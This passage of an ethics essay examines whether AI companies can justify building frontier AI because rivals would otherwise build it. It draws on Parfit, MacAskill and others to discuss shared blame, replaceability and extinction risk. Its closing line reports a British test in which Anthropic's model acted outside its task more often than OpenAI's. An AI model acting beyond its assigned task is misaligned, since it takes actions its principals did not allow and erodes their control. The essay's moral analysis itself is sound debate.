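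George's kind of integrity matters more for some AI workers than for others. Amodei wants powerful AI to exist, so building it doesn't betray his convictions, whether or not he is right to build it. An engineer who wants a worldwide halt but spends each day making models more capable is much closer to George. George's case shows that people aren't always obliged to take a job because they would do it better, but not that people with other convictions act wrongly by taking it.

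Glover wasn't persuaded. He named a "Solzhenitsyn principle" after a passage in the novelist's Nobel lecture, which says roughly that the lie may come to rule the world, but not through me. Glover objects that other people suffer when someone keeps their own hands clean this way. He recalls the old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whom an angel pulls from a lake of fire by an onion, the only thing she ever gave to a beggar. When other sinners cling to her, she kicks them away, insisting that the onion is hers, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks we can admire a Jim who can't bring himself to shoot and still believe he made the wrong decision.

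### When each of several people does enough

Derek Parfit (1984), in a chapter called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", rejects the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. In his example, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without his shot. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody on its own.

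Parfit defines the guilty group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if all of them had acted differently. That includes X and Y but not Fred Astaire, because adding Astaire changes nothing. Suppose three companies can build superintelligence, all three are trying, and one company's system kills everyone. If only one had stopped, another would have built something just as deadly, but if all three had stopped, everyone would have lived. By this definition, all three belong to the group that did the harm, and none can use the other two as an excuse.

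This fits companies in a race better than it fits George. The companies are all already building, like two people who have both fired, whereas the chemist who would replace George hasn't done anything yet.

Parfit treats good deeds somewhat differently. Suppose you are one of four people who can save 100 trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to take your place. Parfit thinks you should let that person do so and save ten other people instead. You have no reason to join a rescue that doesn't need you, although joining in a killing is wrong even if your help isn't needed. On this view, a company gets little credit for cures that others would have found, but is still to blame for a catastrophe that others would have caused.

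Another of Parfit's cases does support the safer-company argument. X tricks someone into drinking poison that will cause a painful death within minutes. Y can save a different person's life, but only in a way that immediately and painlessly kills the poisoned victim. Parfit thinks Y should do it because the victim loses almost nothing, another person lives, and X is the real murderer.

A careful developer could say that its reckless rivals are X and that it is Y. That comparison holds only if the rivals will cause a disaster whatever the careful developer does. If each company is racing only because it expects the others to, each can call the others X, even though they would all have been safe if they had stopped together.

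Parfit adds that people who have done the best they could, given what others were doing, may still have fallen short. They should ask whether they belong to a group that could have done better together, and if they could have persuaded the group to do so, they ought to have. So a company that says "others would build it anyway" should seriously try to get those others to stop. Amodei's call for pacing is part of such an attempt. But he considers even a joint halt undesirable, so he can't blame only his rivals for the lack of one.

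People who make this excuse also tend to treat a small effect as no effect. Parfit argues that a nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If one developer's work raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be about 8,000, given the eight billion people alive. So a developer can do a great deal of harm even if it is almost completely replaceable, and leaving would also do a great deal of harm if it raised the risk even slightly.

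### Doing the job better than a replacement

William MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, uses replaceability as a reason to take a controversial job. In his example, a graduate called Sophie could save ten lives a week as a charity worker, but the next applicant would save nine, so her taking the job would save only one more. If she became a petrochemical engineer instead, she would probably add no emissions, because someone else would have done the same work. She could also donate much of her salary, and might find ways to reduce the company's emissions.

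MacAskill thinks that the people most harmed by climate change, if they were well informed, would all ask Sophie to take the job, because it could help them and wouldn't make them worse off.

His test suits AI because extinction would harm everyone, whichever company caused it. Well-informed people have a reason to want a developer working on AI if its presence lowers the total risk, but not if it raises it. The test therefore doesn't justify a developer that wrongly believes it lowers the risk. Passing the test also isn't the same as having permission, since nobody has asked the public.

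Smaller accidents harm particular victims. Hugging Face might not have been attacked if another company had been in OpenAI's place, though someone else might have been harmed instead. MacAskill compares a person who does less harm than their replacement would, but to different people, to someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. If the person does at least as much harm as the replacement would, the separate benefits must be much larger than the harm to justify it, so killing 100 civilians to save 101 others would not be justified.

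His main historical example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. If working for an evil organisation were always wrong, Schindler would have acted wrongly. But he ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A frontier developer that leads the field does the opposite. A company that followed Schindler's example would stay behind the leaders and try to slow them down.

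MacAskill's argument also depends on comparing a worker with a single replacement. In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) had already argued that replacements form a chain. If an engineer joins Anthropic, the candidate who would have got the job may go to OpenAI and displace somebody there. So the AI industry may gain an extra engineer even if Anthropic would have filled the job anyway.

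The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, later retreated from its emphasis on replaceability. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it warned that without a much more detailed analysis, nobody should be confident that they have little impact, and that people who suit a job well probably aren't especially replaceable. This is awkward for a company that claims exceptional talent but says its exit would hardly slow anyone. Anthropic could reply that it is exceptional only in its care, but that is hard to believe given its leading models.

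### How far one may take part

Many people would refuse some jobs no matter how bad their replacement would be. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they could get away with being 90% as brutal as their colleagues. The prisoners would be slightly better off, but taking the job still seems wrong. A deontological bar is a rule that forbids an act like this even if it seems to have good consequences.

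Alexander looks for a rule to settle whether people may support the least irresponsible AI company. He thinks "Act as you would want everyone to act" fails because it would require Ukraine to abolish its army. He tentatively prefers a rule with an exception: don't do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless others already break the norm and you would therefore lose by keeping it. He thinks the exception covers supporting an AI company, since tens of thousands of people already work for such companies, but he notices that it would also let the guard take the job.

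It may help to compare the harm someone would do with the net harm they would prevent. Jim kills one person and saves 19. The guard inflicts nine units of brutality for every unit he prevents. In the earlier example with invented risks, one company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it keeps out a developer with a 12% chance, it creates five percentage points of risk for every point it removes on net. If it keeps out a developer with a 30% chance, it removes two points on net for every point it creates.

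By this measure too, the safer-company argument is stronger for a country than for Anthropic alone. No ratio separates right from wrong, and a strict consequentialist would accept any overall reduction in harm. But the comparison explains why people can admire Schindler and still refuse to serve as a slightly kinder guard.

A reply to Alexander, *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, argues that whether someone breaks a rule depends partly on what they believe. For example, a person who sincerely repeats a falsehood isn't lying. A company that honestly believes it lowers the total risk might likewise not be breaking a rule against knowingly endangering everyone. But a company that had never considered the danger would be even easier to excuse. The rule would therefore also have to require companies to investigate the danger, because otherwise they would have a reason to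 avoid learning about it.

### Whether the duty to stop is unconditional

Häggström thinks the duty to delay or avoid destroying the world is unconditional, and he rejects trades of this kind. But it isn't clear whether the duty is to prevent the end of the world or only to avoid causing it.

If the duty is to prevent the end, a company should stay in the race whenever leaving would bring the end closer, so what it should do depends on its rivals after all. If the duty is to avoid causing the end, the company must stop unconditionally. But that is a version of the Solzhenitsyn principle, and Glover would object that the rest of humanity might suffer so that the company can avoid doing wrong itself.

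That objection is only as strong as the evidence that leaving would make things worse. If Jim refused, 19 more people would certainly die than if he agreed. But if nobody can tell whether Anthropic's exit would raise or lower the total risk, nobody can say that it would leave others worse off, and the ordinary duty not to endanger people could reasonably be the deciding consideration.

Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist but suspects that building superintelligence in these conditions is "deontologically evil". In one heading, he extends this to building anything that might kill everyone. Taken literally, "might" would cover some biological research with a minute chance of disaster, so the rule needs a threshold. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade would exceed almost any threshold people would accept, although it isn't an estimate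 of Anthropic's share of that risk. Unlike Häggström, Mowshowitz allows that a good enough reason could justify continuing, so he seems to mean a strong presumption against building it rather than an absolute ban.

### Soldiers, militias and doomsday devices

Much of the argument between Alexander and Pace consists of analogies. They differ in whether the worse side carries on if you refuse, and in whether your own side could cause the disaster you fear:

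| Analogy | Offered by | Does the worse side carry on? | Could your side cause the disaster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting the Democrats | Alexander | Yes | Not in the same way |
| Fighting for Ukraine | Alexander | Yes | No |
| Keeping nuclear weapons | Alexander | Yes | Yes |
| Staying on Twitter | Alexander | Yes | Hardly |
| A second militia in Mexico | Pace | No, the government has stopped it | Yes |
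| Thirdistan's nuclear weapons | Pace | No, another country has stopped it | Yes |
| Joining FaceSpace | Pace | Yes | Yes |
| A second doomsday device | Pace | Yes | Yes |

If the replacement claim is true, a frontier developer belongs with nuclear weapons, FaceSpace and the doomsday device, the analogies that have "yes" in both columns. The nuclear comparison is Alexander's best, but a country can deter its enemies with weapons it never fires, while an AI company has to train and run its models to get any money or influence from them.

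In Pace's doomsday example, you work for a company devoted to AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. Your company decides to build one too, because its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether you should stay or quit and condemn both companies. Quitting seems right, partly because your company's advantage is so slight and partly because a doomsday device has no good use. The case for staying would be stronger if your company were far safer than its competitor, or if it were building something with a good use, such as an AI that cured diseases.

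Alexander's election analogy has a different weakness. If a Democratic candidate drops out halfway through the race, the Republican wins, so everyone knows who the replacement is. But several companies would remain without Anthropic, and the next in line isn't the worst of them. Alexander acknowledges that none of his analogies is perfect.

### Believing oneself to be the careful one

A company that says it would build AI more safely than the company that would replace it is judging its own case. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Alexander explains why such judgements deserve suspicion, though his example is assassination. Someone may correctly foresee that killing a bad leader would turn out well, but far more people think they are brilliant forecasters than really are. Everyone should therefore either doubt such forecasts or agree not to act on them.

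AI companies have the same problem. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe they are the most careful of the three, at least two are wrong. Money, status and interesting work give them a motive to believe it. People who expect to be careless with dangerous AI are also less likely to found companies to build it, so most founders will trust themselves to be careful, whether or not they should.

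A company's sincere belief that it is the most careful developer is weak evidence if careless companies would often believe the same about themselves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company starts with a one-in-three chance of being the most careful. If it is, it will believe so 90% of the time. If it isn't, pride and self-interest will still lead it to believe so 60% of the time. Its belief should then raise the chance only to 43%.

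A founder could have sincerely believed for years that AI is dangerous and still have let ambition influence the belief that their own company is the right one to build it. The early warnings that Alexander cites as evidence of AI leaders' sincerity therefore don't settle whether ambition played a part.

MacAskill considers a similar worry about people who take lucrative jobs in order to donate, which is that their colleagues might gradually corrupt them and they might keep the money. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly or sign a legally binding deed, and he doesn't think the risk undermines his main argument. The risk is more serious for an AI developer, because a corrupted developer becomes the careless builder it meant to keep out, while a corrupted philanthropist may do no more harm at work than a replacement would. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a public declaration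 of the kind MacAskill recommends, but the company dropped it, which would have been harder to do if the pledge had been legally binding.

The excuse also becomes more harmful as more people learn to use it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises Glover's discussion of the worry that people would use bad "it makes no difference" arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour. Glover thought a consequentialist could keep such a doctrine secret without inconsistency. AI companies and governments make their version of the argument in public, where rivals can hear it and conclude that the race will continue.

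A company that wanted to avoid fooling itself could say in advance what would count as evidence that it wasn't the careful one, and let people with no stake in the company judge. Those judges would have to count results such as the British test in which Anthropic's model acted outside its task more often than OpenAI's.
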